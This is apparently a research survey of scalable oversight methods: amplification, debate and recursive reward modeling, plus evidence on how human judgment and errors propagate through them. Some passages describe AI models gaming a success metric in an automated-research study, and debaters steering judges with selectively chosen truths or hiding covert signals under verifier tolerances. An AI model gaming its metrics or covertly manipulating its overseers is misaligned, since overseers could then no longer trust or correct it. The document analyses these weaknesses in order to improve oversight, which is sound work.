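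In this method, the questions in the training sample determine which levels the human works at. If the sample contained only questions about whole transit systems, *H* would never show how to estimate the cost of one route. The sample therefore has to include subquestions as well as the questions that people care about, and Christiano and colleagues make the designer responsible for choosing it. The human may have less to do as *X* improves. Christiano and colleagues expect that *X* might eventually take over finding useful subquestions, and Hubinger notes that the model can take the human's place for a fixed share of the questions, or more often when it is confident.

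### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems. In each, *X* received data, such as a network of linked points, and had to answer questions about it. The researchers used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person as *H*, and the table shows how many times they queried it.

| Task | What the model had to work out | Queries to *H* |
|---|---|---|
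| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group of connected points to which a given point belongs | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
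| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, for example, *H* finds where an item ends up after six shuffles by asking *X* where it is after three, then where an item starting from that position would be after three more. A question about three shuffles splits into questions about single shuffles, whose results *H* can look up directly. A question about 63 shuffles takes five successive splits to reach single shuffles.

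*X* learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labeled examples. Christiano and colleagues say amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, and they report 6,000 to 24,000 per task. It also needed about twice as much computation per question. They think it needed fewer examples because *H*′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which is simpler than learning to solve the whole task.

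The experiment shows that this kind of training can remain stable even though *X* learns from a system that includes *X*. At each added level, the combined system was slightly less accurate than *X* had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers from *X* to produce one correct answer.

It provides no evidence about human judgment. Christiano and colleagues say it doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would split them up. The tasks also had answers that a computer could check, although the method is meant to work without them. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more examples from *H*.

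*X* also stops using the tree of questions after training. It answers directly and may have learned a completely different way of reaching the answer. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But a person who approved every split hasn't necessarily approved how the trained model reasons.

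### Feedback on the whole game or on each step

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. They write that the human's feedback is "about the whole game" in debate and "per step" in amplification. In the holiday debate, the human would say only who won, and Alice would have to learn from many such verdicts that raising the passport problem was a good move. In amplification, the human would have to think of asking whether the passport will arrive in time, then decide what the answer means for the trip. The human doesn't have to think of that question in debate, because Alice raises the problem to help herself win.

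Amplification can be described as three modules: a Questioner that produces subquestions, an Answerer that answers them, and a Checker that combines the answers. The Answerer corresponds to one of the debaters and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner differs from the other debater because it learns to ask what a human would ask rather than to defeat an opponent. Debate therefore has two powerful agents and a judge, while amplification has one powerful agent and two modules that imitate people. In theory, the two methods should be able to solve similar problems, since PSPACE can be defined either by games of polynomial length or by recursion of polynomial depth.

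Two changes would bring the methods closer together. Designers could make amplification more like debate by training the Questioner against the Answerer, to help the Checker find inconsistencies. In the dispute over the firm's profit, a Questioner that imitates people might ask for the same routine totals every time, while an adversarial one would learn to ask about the office whose figures don't add up. Amplification would then no longer depend on humans thinking of probing enough questions. It would also lose its disadvantage on questions with many options, such as choosing among 1,000 holiday destinations. The human would have less influence over which questions the system asks, but would still show the Checker how to use the answers.

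The other change would train the debaters on statements written by people, making debate more like amplification. Human input would then shape individual moves as well as the final result. According to Irving and colleagues, designers could also choose whether to reward a model for its results or have it imitate examples.

Recursive reward modeling already resembles debate when the assistant's job is to find faults. Suppose A₂ proposes a plan *x*, and A₁ names the plan's greatest weakness, *y*. The user decides whether *y* really is a weakness and how serious it is, then judges the plan in light of it. If the user's judgment is a simple pass or fail, written φ(*x*, *y*), then A₂ needs a plan that passes whatever weakness A₁ names:

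∃*x* ∀*y*. φ(*x*, *y*)

This is the same formula as for a debate with one statement and one reply. But Leike has remarked that in practice the human is more closely involved in recursive reward modeling than in debate. The user's judgments also don't have to be pass or fail, and the agents aren't limited to text. The user assesses the criticism as well as the plan, and each assessment trains a different agent.

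The user still doesn't have to judge how A₂ arrived at its plan. In recursive reward modeling, people may give feedback on an agent's reasoning but need only rate its results, whereas in amplification they demonstrate the reasoning. Leike and colleagues expect that imitating expert reasoning would produce agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but perhaps too expensive to compete. Hubinger adds that ratings may be easier to collect than demonstrations. He also notes that reward modeling can find ideas and long-term strategies no human would have produced, which makes it potentially more capable and more dangerous.

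### Where the proposals stood in 2025 and 2026

Neither proposal had become an established way of training advanced models by 2026. In January of that year, Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that nobody had yet worked out how to supervise models whose actions people can't understand. Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers had focused on hard, fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so their methods had little to improve.

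Leike's immediate goal had also become more modest than supervising ever more capable agents through a long series of assistants. He now wanted to build one AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and that they have reason to trust more than themselves. People would still be able to read and understand its work, and it could then work out how to align more capable systems. This plan still uses a trusted agent to deal with a stronger one, but it relies mostly on a single step.

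Some companies already use AI to help people evaluate AI output at one level. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI adopted automated code review because AI systems write more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the AI reviewer examined every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer worked much better when it could see the whole code base instead of only the changed lines. The same Codex model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. Developers' approval can't rule this out, because developers may miss the same bugs.

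Researchers are also still improving reward modeling at a single level. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) proposes training a model against a reward model until the model's true performance begins to suffer. Training then pauses while an expert writes comments on the output, which the researchers use to update the reward model before training resumes. Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much easier to exploit. The expert gives feedback repeatedly during training but doesn't train a series of assistants.

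Process reward models also give feedback below the level of the final answer, by scoring the individual steps in a model's reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step can often be checked by itself. Open-ended work by AI agents often has no labels for individual steps.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested having a weak model, in place of a human, train a stronger one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to do this. The scale ran from 0, where the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers had achieved 0.23 after seven days, and the Claude models reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and less well on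 programming (0.47), but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems.

The study had a single numerical measure of success, which most alignment research lacks, and the models still tried to game it. One ignored the weak teacher and told the stronger model to choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. Anthropic's researchers disqualified such entries and concluded that people need to inspect the methods of automated researchers as well as their results.

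## What it means for human judgment to decide the outcome

Debate and the hierarchical methods both aim to let AI systems do most of the work while human judgment remains decisive. "Decisive" can mean at least four things here:

1. Counterfactual dependence: if the human had given a different verdict and nothing else had changed, the outcome would have been different.
2. Share: the human does a large fraction of all the evaluating behind the outcome.
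3. Traceability: every claim that the outcome relies on is one that a human accepted, or follows from such claims by a rule that a human accepted.
4. Standard-setting: the human's view of what is good determines which outcomes the system favors, so a different view would have led it to favor different ones.

An arrangement can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

### If the verdict had been different

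*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents both arrangements as networks of arrows. In these diagrams, a path should lead from X to Y only if an outside change to X could affect Y. In the diagram of debate, the user's judgment leads directly to each debater's reward. In reward modeling, the human's preferences affect the reward only through feedback data, and any earlier agents that assist the user help produce this data. A change in the human's judgment could therefore change the outcome in both cases, but less directly in the hierarchy.

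In the dispute over the firm's profit, a ruling for Alice instead of Bob would let the false figure of 10.0 million stand. If a human who judges at every level changed the rating of one ledger, the ledger assistant would learn something slightly different, but the final figure might still get the same rating. This contrast is clearest when a single debate settles a question, since one debate verdict among thousands in training also has little effect.

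Counterfactual dependence seems to be a weak requirement, because it is just as easy to achieve when the question is whether the firm is well run. Somebody still has to win the debate. Suppose an auditor signs every set of accounts without reading it, and no accounts can go out unsigned. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required signature like this a gate. The outcome depends on the auditor's verdict, even though the auditor would have signed the accounts whatever was in them. Baum and Laux conclude that someone can be a necessary part of a process and still provide no oversight.

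The missing condition is that the auditor would have refused if the accounts had been false. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) include a similar condition in their account of control, which they developed for autonomous weapons. They adapt the condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Their version, which they call tracking, is that a system is under human control only if it responds to both the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons.

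In the hierarchy, a human who approves every ledger trains an assistant to approve every ledger. A debate judge can't approve everything, since one side has to lose, so the nearest equivalent is a judge who always rules for the first speaker. Then nothing the debaters say affects their rewards, and training gives neither a reason to be honest.

Such judges aren't necessarily lazy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes approval as little more than a formality when reviewers lack good evidence, time to study it, or the power to intervene. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what reviewers detect and how well they intervene, instead of just checking that an approval step exists. The firm could do this by adding a false ledger to the true ones and seeing whether the verdict changes.

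### How much the human checks, and what the rest relies on

The debate judge checks three sums and one ledger, which is 4 of the 85 items, or just under 5%. The level-anchored human rates 11 items, or 13%. Both shares shrink as the tree gets deeper. With three more splits, the firm would have 5,461 items, and the debate judge would check seven of them.

The share is also a poor guide to whether the human catches mistakes. Someone who opened 32 of the 64 ledgers at random would do half of the ledger checking and still miss the false one half the time. The debate judge finds it by opening one ledger, if Bob knows where it is. Counting items is even less informative when the question is whether the firm is well run, because one decision about how much staff turnover matters could affect the answer more than dozens of routine office reviews.

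Traceability concerns the items that the human didn't check. Suppose Alice reports the true profit of 9.7 million, Bob disputes one ledger anyway, and the judge finds that it matches its receipts. The other 63 ledger figures stand because Bob could have disputed them and didn't. The judge has accepted the rule that a claim may stand if a capable opponent could have attacked it but chose to attack something else. This satisfies traceability, but the rule is only as reliable as Bob's knowledge of the ledgers.

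In the hierarchy, the human rated four ledgers, and the other 60 figures depend on the assistant that learned from those ratings. No one has written down or accepted the standard it applies to ledgers. The human has accepted more individual items than the debate judge has, but the connection between those items and the rest is harder to inspect.

The claim that the firm is well run is even harder to trace, because nobody has a simple rule for deriving it from claims about the regions. The level-anchored human makes at least a sample of the judgments about how such claims combine, while the debate judge makes only those on the path the debaters take.

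Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define a less demanding condition called tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. That person needn't have accepted each claim. Even this condition can fail when one person has the knowledge and another has the responsibility. In their military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The firm would have the same problem if the people who trained the ledger assistant knew that it missed forged receipts, but the person signing the accounts didn't.

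### Who decides what counts as good

The human's standard has little effect on the profit figure, which comes from adding up receipts, but a large effect on the judgment of whether the firm is well run. One person may consider a region badly run if it loses a third of its staff each year, while another may think this is normal for seasonal work.

In the hierarchy, the human can teach separate standards for offices, regions and the whole firm. The debate judge gives only one verdict, but the debaters try to anticipate it. If Bob expects the judge to ignore turnover, he won't raise it. The judge's standard can therefore affect which points go unmentioned, as long as the debaters predict it accurately.

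The debaters still choose what the verdict is about. If they argue only about turnover in the northern region, the judge never has to decide how much a poor safety record in the south should count. A human who judges at every level has more control over which questions get decided, but sees each region through reports from lower levels. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details.

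An assistant may also learn a different standard from the one the human meant to teach. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. If the well-run offices the human rated also wrote tidy reports, the office assistant might learn to favor tidy reports. The mistake would appear only when a badly run office wrote a tidy report or a well-run one wrote a messy report.

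Even an accurate assistant can leave the human at the top with little to decide. Suppose all four regional reports describe their region as "well managed, with acceptable staff turnover." The outcome still depends on whether the human approves or rejects the reports, but the word "acceptable" already contains the value judgment the human was supposed to make.

For such cases, Baum and Laux ask whether the human could, in principle, have reached the same judgment independently. They describe a doctor who supervises a warning system in an intensive care unit. After long use, the system's predictions have reshaped the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger, and this influence remains even when the doctor overrules the system. Baum and Laux consider this oversight precarious, because a supervisor must be able to assess a system at least partly independently of it.

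In the hierarchy, human ratings taught the assistants what "acceptable" means, so the value judgment is still the human's if the assistants learned that standard accurately and the same person, with the same views, gave the ratings. If a different team rated the offices, the human at the top inherits that team's standard. Leike and colleagues leave open whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of different users. A regional report that gave the turnover rate next to the assessment would let the reader reconsider the assessment. In a debate, Bob has a reason to supply that number whenever it would help him win.

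### Steering a judge with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict and still have seen only what a debater wanted to show. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can prove it with true evidence. But if the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, it can choose evidence that supports that explanation. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but may also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

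Holland and colleagues give each debater a task objective Φ, which is to win, and a latent objective Ψ, which is some further effect on what the judge learns. The debater maximizes

Φ + λΨ

where λ is the weight of the further effect, and it considers only strategies that keep its expected task performance above a set threshold. The problem arises whenever several winning arguments differ in their further effects.

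One proven result concerns a version of the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Alice goes through a long computation and reports, at each step, the probability that the next binary digit is 1. If Bob disputes a report, the verifier samples that step and rules against Alice if her report is off by 1/(4*d*) or more, where *d* is larger for computations in which small errors can have a big effect on the final answer. The verifier must allow some error because it samples randomly, and Alice can exploit this tolerance. She signals a hidden yes-or-no fact by raising every report by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and lowering it by Δ if the answer is no.

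As long as each shift Δ stays below 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation returns a yes. The information the transcript carries about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it levels off. For the least error-sensitive computations the theorem covers, *d* is 150, so each shift must be smaller than 1/2,400. One shift of that size reveals almost nothing, and the information becomes substantial only over a very long exchange. If Alice halves the shift, she needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount of information.

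Even an unbiased choice among correct answers can carry extra information. In another of their examples, a program searches a list at random until it finds a marked entry. One half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but three times out of four the program finds one in the half that has more. Similarly, if the firm had several false ledgers, Bob could win by pointing to any of them, and his choice would affect which manager the judge came to distrust.

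This is a mathematical result about how much an observer could infer from a transcript. Holland and colleagues did not test whether human judges notice such signals or form false beliefs because of them. As a partial defense, they propose letting Bob also challenge Alice when her reports lean in one direction over many steps. Checking *W* steps together reveals shifts of about 1/(*d*√*W*), so a window of 256 steps would catch a shift of 1/(16*d*). An unbiased Alice defending a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable lean would win less than 1% of the time. The check adds work for the verifier and addresses only persistent shifts of this kind.

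*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether the way debaters present evidence affects human judges. The researchers generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits and told the debaters to use only facts from the story. In 64 of the debates, one side anchored the judge on early information, spoke at greater length, used jargon or committed logical fallacies. The researchers assigned these techniques equally often to the right side and the wrong side. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

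The fallacies make this an imperfect test of framing with true statements. The researchers also kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and no technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. Speaking order is closer to pure framing, because both sides opened with true facts that favored them, without any argument. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a technique, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

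This experiment fixed the debaters' sides in advance, as did *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which also forbade debaters to concede. Under the 2018 proposal, both debaters may defend the true answer, which removes one reason to slant the evidence. But training rewards whatever wins, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether trained debaters would discover these techniques by themselves.

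A judge under this kind of influence still has what *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) calls causal power, the ability to affect what an AI system does, but may lack what it calls self-control, agency over one's own actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly write that a manipulated person's behavior responds to someone else's reasons, not their own.

The same objection applies to the helpers in a hierarchy. An assistant summarizing an office can choose which of many true findings to include, and the human may rate several summaries as equally good. The assistant has less reason than a debater to favor one conclusion, because its reward depends on how the human rates its help, not on whether the office passes. But it has no opponent who gains by pointing out what it omitted, unless the designers add one. A slanted summary can therefore go unnoticed more easily, and if one assistant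 helps with thousands of evaluations, the same slant can affect them all.

### The argument for a single verdict

The case for debate rests on four premises:

1. People can correctly judge a narrow dispute once both sides have finished arguing about it.
2. Refuting a false or misleading claim is easier than getting away with one.
3. The result of the narrow dispute settles the larger question.
4. Debaters can predict the judge, so they open with answers that would survive a challenge.

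If all four hold, human judgment determines the whole answer, including the parts that no human reads.

The main threat to the premise about narrow disputes is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, or giving more weight to those who judge well. They add that it may be enough to know which kinds of question people judge badly. These proposals still need testing, and the method might have to exclude some questions.

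A misleading selection of facts challenges the premise about refutation, because it contains nothing false to refute. Irving and colleagues answer that Bob can expose the selection and the judge can penalize Alice for it. This gives Bob a reason to reveal omissions that affect the verdict. He has no such reason in the bridge example, where the bridge is unsafe whoever neglected it, unless the judge also penalizes slant on matters outside the question. The judge would then have to decide which omissions were unfair, even though any short argument leaves out nearly everything.

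It is doubtful that one dispute can settle whether the firm is well run. Irving and colleagues propose that Alice summarize all the evidence and Bob challenge any part of her summary. If she calls turnover in the north a minor weakness, Bob can dispute the word "minor." Alice and Bob then weigh the evidence within the debate, but the judge has to understand their method. If it relies on statistics the judge has never learned, Alice must first convince the judge that the statistics are sound, which may be impossible.

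Debaters who can predict the judge can also see the judge's weaknesses, and they will use jargon if they expect it to impress. An opponent can try to correct such a bias as well as exploit it, so Irving and colleagues conclude that strategic debaters would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only a small share of participants spotted the techniques. This is some evidence that strategic debaters would hurt, although the debaters in that experiment were not told to expose the techniques.

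### The argument for judging every level

The case for the hierarchy has three premises:

1. At each level, the human can judge the work with help from assistants that learned from human ratings lower down.
2. The assistants apply the human's standard correctly to the items that no human rates.
3. Work that meets the standard at every level is also good as a whole.

One objection to the premise about assisted judgment is that the human can't assess what the assistants leave out. Leike and colleagues would have another agent look for omissions, and the human has already rated the assistants on smaller pieces of work. Those ratings are good evidence about ledgers, which the human compared with the receipts, but weaker evidence about regional reports, which the human can't compare with everything they summarize.

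The assistant that rewards tidy reports is an example of how the premise about unrated items could fail. In reply, Leike and colleagues point out that reward modeling separates what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. If an office manager agent does badly, developers can ask whether its reward model contains the wrong standard or the agent has failed to follow a good one. With a final verdict on a debate, they have no separate model of the standard to examine. But a reward model is itself a trained network, so this advantage exists only if developers can find out what it has learned.

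Finally, parts that look good separately may not work together. Each office might earn a high rating by cutting its spare staff, leaving the region with nobody to cover for illness. The hierarchy can address this because the human also rates regions and can mark down one that has no cover. The region's agent then learns from feedback on the level where the problem arose, whereas a debate judge would consider the problem only if Bob raised it. But the human can give that feedback only if the regional report shows that the offices have no spare staff.

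## How mistakes pass upward when people judge each level

Checking the firm's accounts takes 85 judgments, one for each of the 64 ledgers and 21 sums. Suppose people and their assistants make all 85, and each judgment has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. All 85 will be right only about 1.3% of the time (0.95⁸⁵), and on average about four will be wrong. The induction argument for recursive reward modeling avoids this problem only with the assumption that errors don't build up without limit.

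The calculation overstates the danger because it treats every error as fatal. Only one of the 64 ledgers is false. If an assistant wrongly rejects a true ledger, someone has to recheck the receipts, but the reported profit is no less accurate. The false profit gets through only if someone misjudges the false ledger, which happens 5% of the time. People at higher levels may still catch that error, because the office suddenly earns 0.3 million more than usual. If each of the three levels above the ledgers independently caught half of the errors that reached it, the false ledger would go undetected about 0.6% of the time (0.05 × 0.5³).

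Checking each item more than once also helps. If three independent judges decide every item by majority vote, the chance that all 85 verdicts are right rises from 1.3% to 54%, and with five judges it reaches 91%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that uses small steps in a similar way. Splitting a task into *s* steps creates *s* places where it can fail, but also lets the system correct errors at each step. The system discards answers whose form suggests a higher risk of error, particularly of errors that several answers would share.

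That precaution matters because these calculations all assume independent errors. If all 85 judgments were right or wrong together, they would all be right 95% of the time instead of 1.3%. But shared blind spots also stop the higher levels from correcting the lower ones. If everyone above the ledger assistant looks for the same signs of authenticity, a forged receipt that fools the assistant fools them too, and the false ledger survives in the full 5% of cases, eight times as often as before.

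Voting has the same weakness. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance of getting a case that each member is more likely to judge wrongly than rightly. Suppose 2% of ledgers rest on forgeries so good that any given checker would probably accept them. A large committee will then misjudge about 2% of ledgers, however many members it adds. Milder correlation also makes extra votes less valuable. If the correlation between voters' errors is 0.2, a hundred voters are worth about five independent ones (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2)).

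Language models do share errors to this degree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of models scored 72.0% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, 22 percentage points below what it could have scored if the models' errors had been independent. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the score to only 72.2%. On three other tests, the best single model beat every method of combining votes.

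Shi and colleagues found that human and model errors overlapped less than the errors of two models, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.60. A person at each level can therefore contribute something that another model would not, but some kinds of AI help can remove this advantage. In one condition, Google's model Gemini split each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It could then split unresolved subtasks further before drafting a final answer for the rater to review. Overall committee accuracy was slightly higher with this help (64.5%) than without it (62.5%). On the items that Gemini got wrong by itself, however, accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. In the cultural knowledge part of the study, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. This comparison, too, is observational.

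### OpenAI's book-summary experiment

The main test with real people judging at several levels is still the 2021 experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a book, so the algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens, then combined these summaries 10 to 13 at a time into about 20 second-level summaries. It combined those up to eight at a time until one remained. Its input also included its summaries of earlier parts of the book at the same level, for context.

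The people who gave feedback, whom Wu and colleagues call labelers, either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or compared two of the model's summaries and chose the better one. The comparisons were used to train a reward model, as in RLHF. Labelers looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they also considered whether a summary described larger themes instead of listing events. The same model wrote the summaries at every level. The reward for each summary depended only on that summary's quality, so the model got no extra reward when a passage summary made the final summary better.

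Training moved up the tree in three phases. Labelers first worked on the opening passages of each book. They then also worked on the one second-level summary that combined those 10 to 13 passages, a part of the tree Wu and colleagues call the first subtree. In the last phase, they worked on tasks from the whole tree. The researchers had no fixed rule for when to start the next phase and moved on when they thought the model was good enough.

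The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which were in neither GPT-3's original training data nor the project's own book dataset. Two labelers read each book in full, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and about 15% scored 5, and human summaries sometimes received those scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Many read like a list of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

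The full-book summaries also received significantly lower ratings than the summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, because the final summary reflects the errors from every level below it. The ratings don't show how much each level contributed to the drop. Labelers also applied different standards, because they saw only the input text when they rated a single step but had read the book when they rated the final summary.

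Training on the whole tree brought no measurable benefit over training on the first subtree, where people had given feedback on only the two lowest levels and only on the opening of each book. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. They had done little tuning of the largest models, the labels from higher levels were noisy, and only about a third of the sampled training tasks came from the bottom level, although most of the work is at that level. They also couldn't rule out a bug or chance differences between training runs.

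This result is encouraging for saving human time, but it may not carry over to other hierarchies. Every task in the book tree involves shortening a text, so a model that learns to do this at the bottom can also do it at the top. By contrast, an assistant that learns to compare ledgers with receipts learns much less about how to judge whether a region is well run.

### How errors reached the top

An error can start when a model sees only part of a text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage."

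Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge each summary only against its direct input. At the bottom level that input was the book's text, but at every higher level it was a set of model-written summaries. A labeler one level up would therefore have had to accept the proposal of marriage as a fact, and might have marked down a summary that left it out, since a proposal is an important event. In the accounts example, this would be like checking that four ledger figures add up to the office total without opening the ledgers.

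Poor input also made the labelers' judgments less reliable. They agreed with one another less often when they found the input summaries less coherent. Mistakes at lower levels therefore raise the chance of error at higher ones, whereas the ledger calculation assumed a constant 5% at each level. Disagreement among labelers also gives the reward model contradictory training examples. Wu and colleagues concluded that moving up the tree before the lower summaries are passable weakens the training signal.

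Training created another difficulty, because each new model changed the inputs to the level above. A model might learn to combine summaries written by its predecessor, then have to combine its own, which could differ in style and in their typical mistakes. This effect was stronger later in the book and higher in the tree. Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect systematically, but they generally found that more training on passages led to better-rated summaries one level up. So improvements can pass upward as well as errors, which may help explain why training on the first subtree did so well.

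The final summary can also fail when no labeler makes a mistake. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. A clue in a mystery may seem irrelevant until the last pages. If labelers correctly approve every summary that omits such details, the resentment or the clue will be missing from the final summary. This loss comes from how the algorithm divides the book, so more accurate judgments would not prevent it.

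### Letting labelers consult the book

Splitting the task saved a lot of time. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over 1 hour to summarize it. A task from the tree, either writing one summary or making three comparisons, generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues estimated that at the bottom level, reading the passage took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4 minutes and each comparison took 1.5 minutes. In the time labelers spent on 100,000 summaries and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

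Wu and colleagues proposed a remedy that would give up some of this saving. At each level, the labeler would judge the summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and returning to the original text when they were confusing or contradicted one another. At the top, the labeler would then be rating the summary against the book itself. They didn't try this because the model could take in so little text, and it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work somewhat harder.

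At the measured speeds, looking up four passages would add about 10 minutes to a task, so occasional checks would be practical. But the labeler has to know which passages to check. Two summaries that contradict each other give a clear reason to look. A false marriage proposal raises no suspicion in a summary of a novel about marriage, and a missing theme gives the labeler no passage to look up. Four passages chosen at random from 200 would include a particular faulty one only 2% of the time, whereas an opponent in a debate would have a reason to find it.

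Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a version of this remedy using models instead of people. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, summarized books and court documents in stages. In the best version, the model received key sentences from the original text alongside the summaries it had to combine. The researchers then checked the claims in the summaries of one novel by hand. With the added sentences, the share of correct claims rose from 59.1% to 72.7%, and the share with a part that contradicted the book fell from 27.3% to 18.2%.

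These percentages are consistent with as few as 22 claims per summary, so the difference may be only three claims. On larger samples, the average score on an automatic measure, which compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's, also rose, from 42.2 to 45.6 on 194 books and from 48.2 to 49.7 on 151 sets of court documents. But replacing the summaries with original sentences made the results worse. Only 48.8% of claims about the novel were then correct, and the model tended to dwell on casual dialogue and other minor details. Access to the source seems to help most when it supplements the summaries.

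Ou and Lapata checked only one book by hand because hiring several people to read many books would have been too expensive. They cite an earlier estimate that checking the claims about one book takes 10 hours and costs $200 to $250, not counting the time to read it. Newer models can process far more text than GPT-3 could, which removes one of Wu and colleagues' obstacles, but people take as long to read as before.

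### Few newer tests involve people

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 about human feedback at several levels. The closest test is Wen and colleagues' experiment on recursive critiques, although it trained no assistants on the human verdicts. Judges at every level could see the original question and everything written at the levels below. They used this kind of access to the source, which Wu and colleagues' labelers lacked, to correct mistakes. In mathematics, the people who wrote critiques were right 82.5% of the time, while a judge who followed the two answers from the level below, choosing at random when they differed, would have been right 66.4% of the time.

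Models corrected much less in the same arrangement. Wen and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, pairs of its own answers to questions that it often got wrong. It reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was right (little better than choosing at random), and 1.1% when both were wrong. The difficulty of the questions explains part of this, and the model is small by current standards. Still, a hierarchy in which assistants do most of the judging depends on their ability to reject bad work from the level below.

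Other recent work on hierarchies leaves people out altogether. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) studied a series of models in which each oversees the next, stronger one. Adding levels narrows each gap in ability but creates another point at which oversight can fail, so there can be a best number of levels. Engels fitted the success-rate calculation to results from four games. For a total gap of 400 Elo points (in chess, the weaker player would score about one point in eleven games), the estimated success rate for the whole series was 51.7% in debate, but only 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. Success became less likely as the systems under oversight grew stronger.

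Researchers now also have models judge the intermediate levels during training. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that hands subtasks to copies of itself. The model writes criteria for success before a copy starts, then scores the copy's work against them. This outperformed earlier methods by an average of 5.4 percentage points on one set of text-based tasks and 13.1 on another. To keep the model from learning to write criteria that its own work met too easily, the researchers trained it to write criteria under which successful attempts scored higher than failed ones. A program or another model decided which attempts had succeeded.

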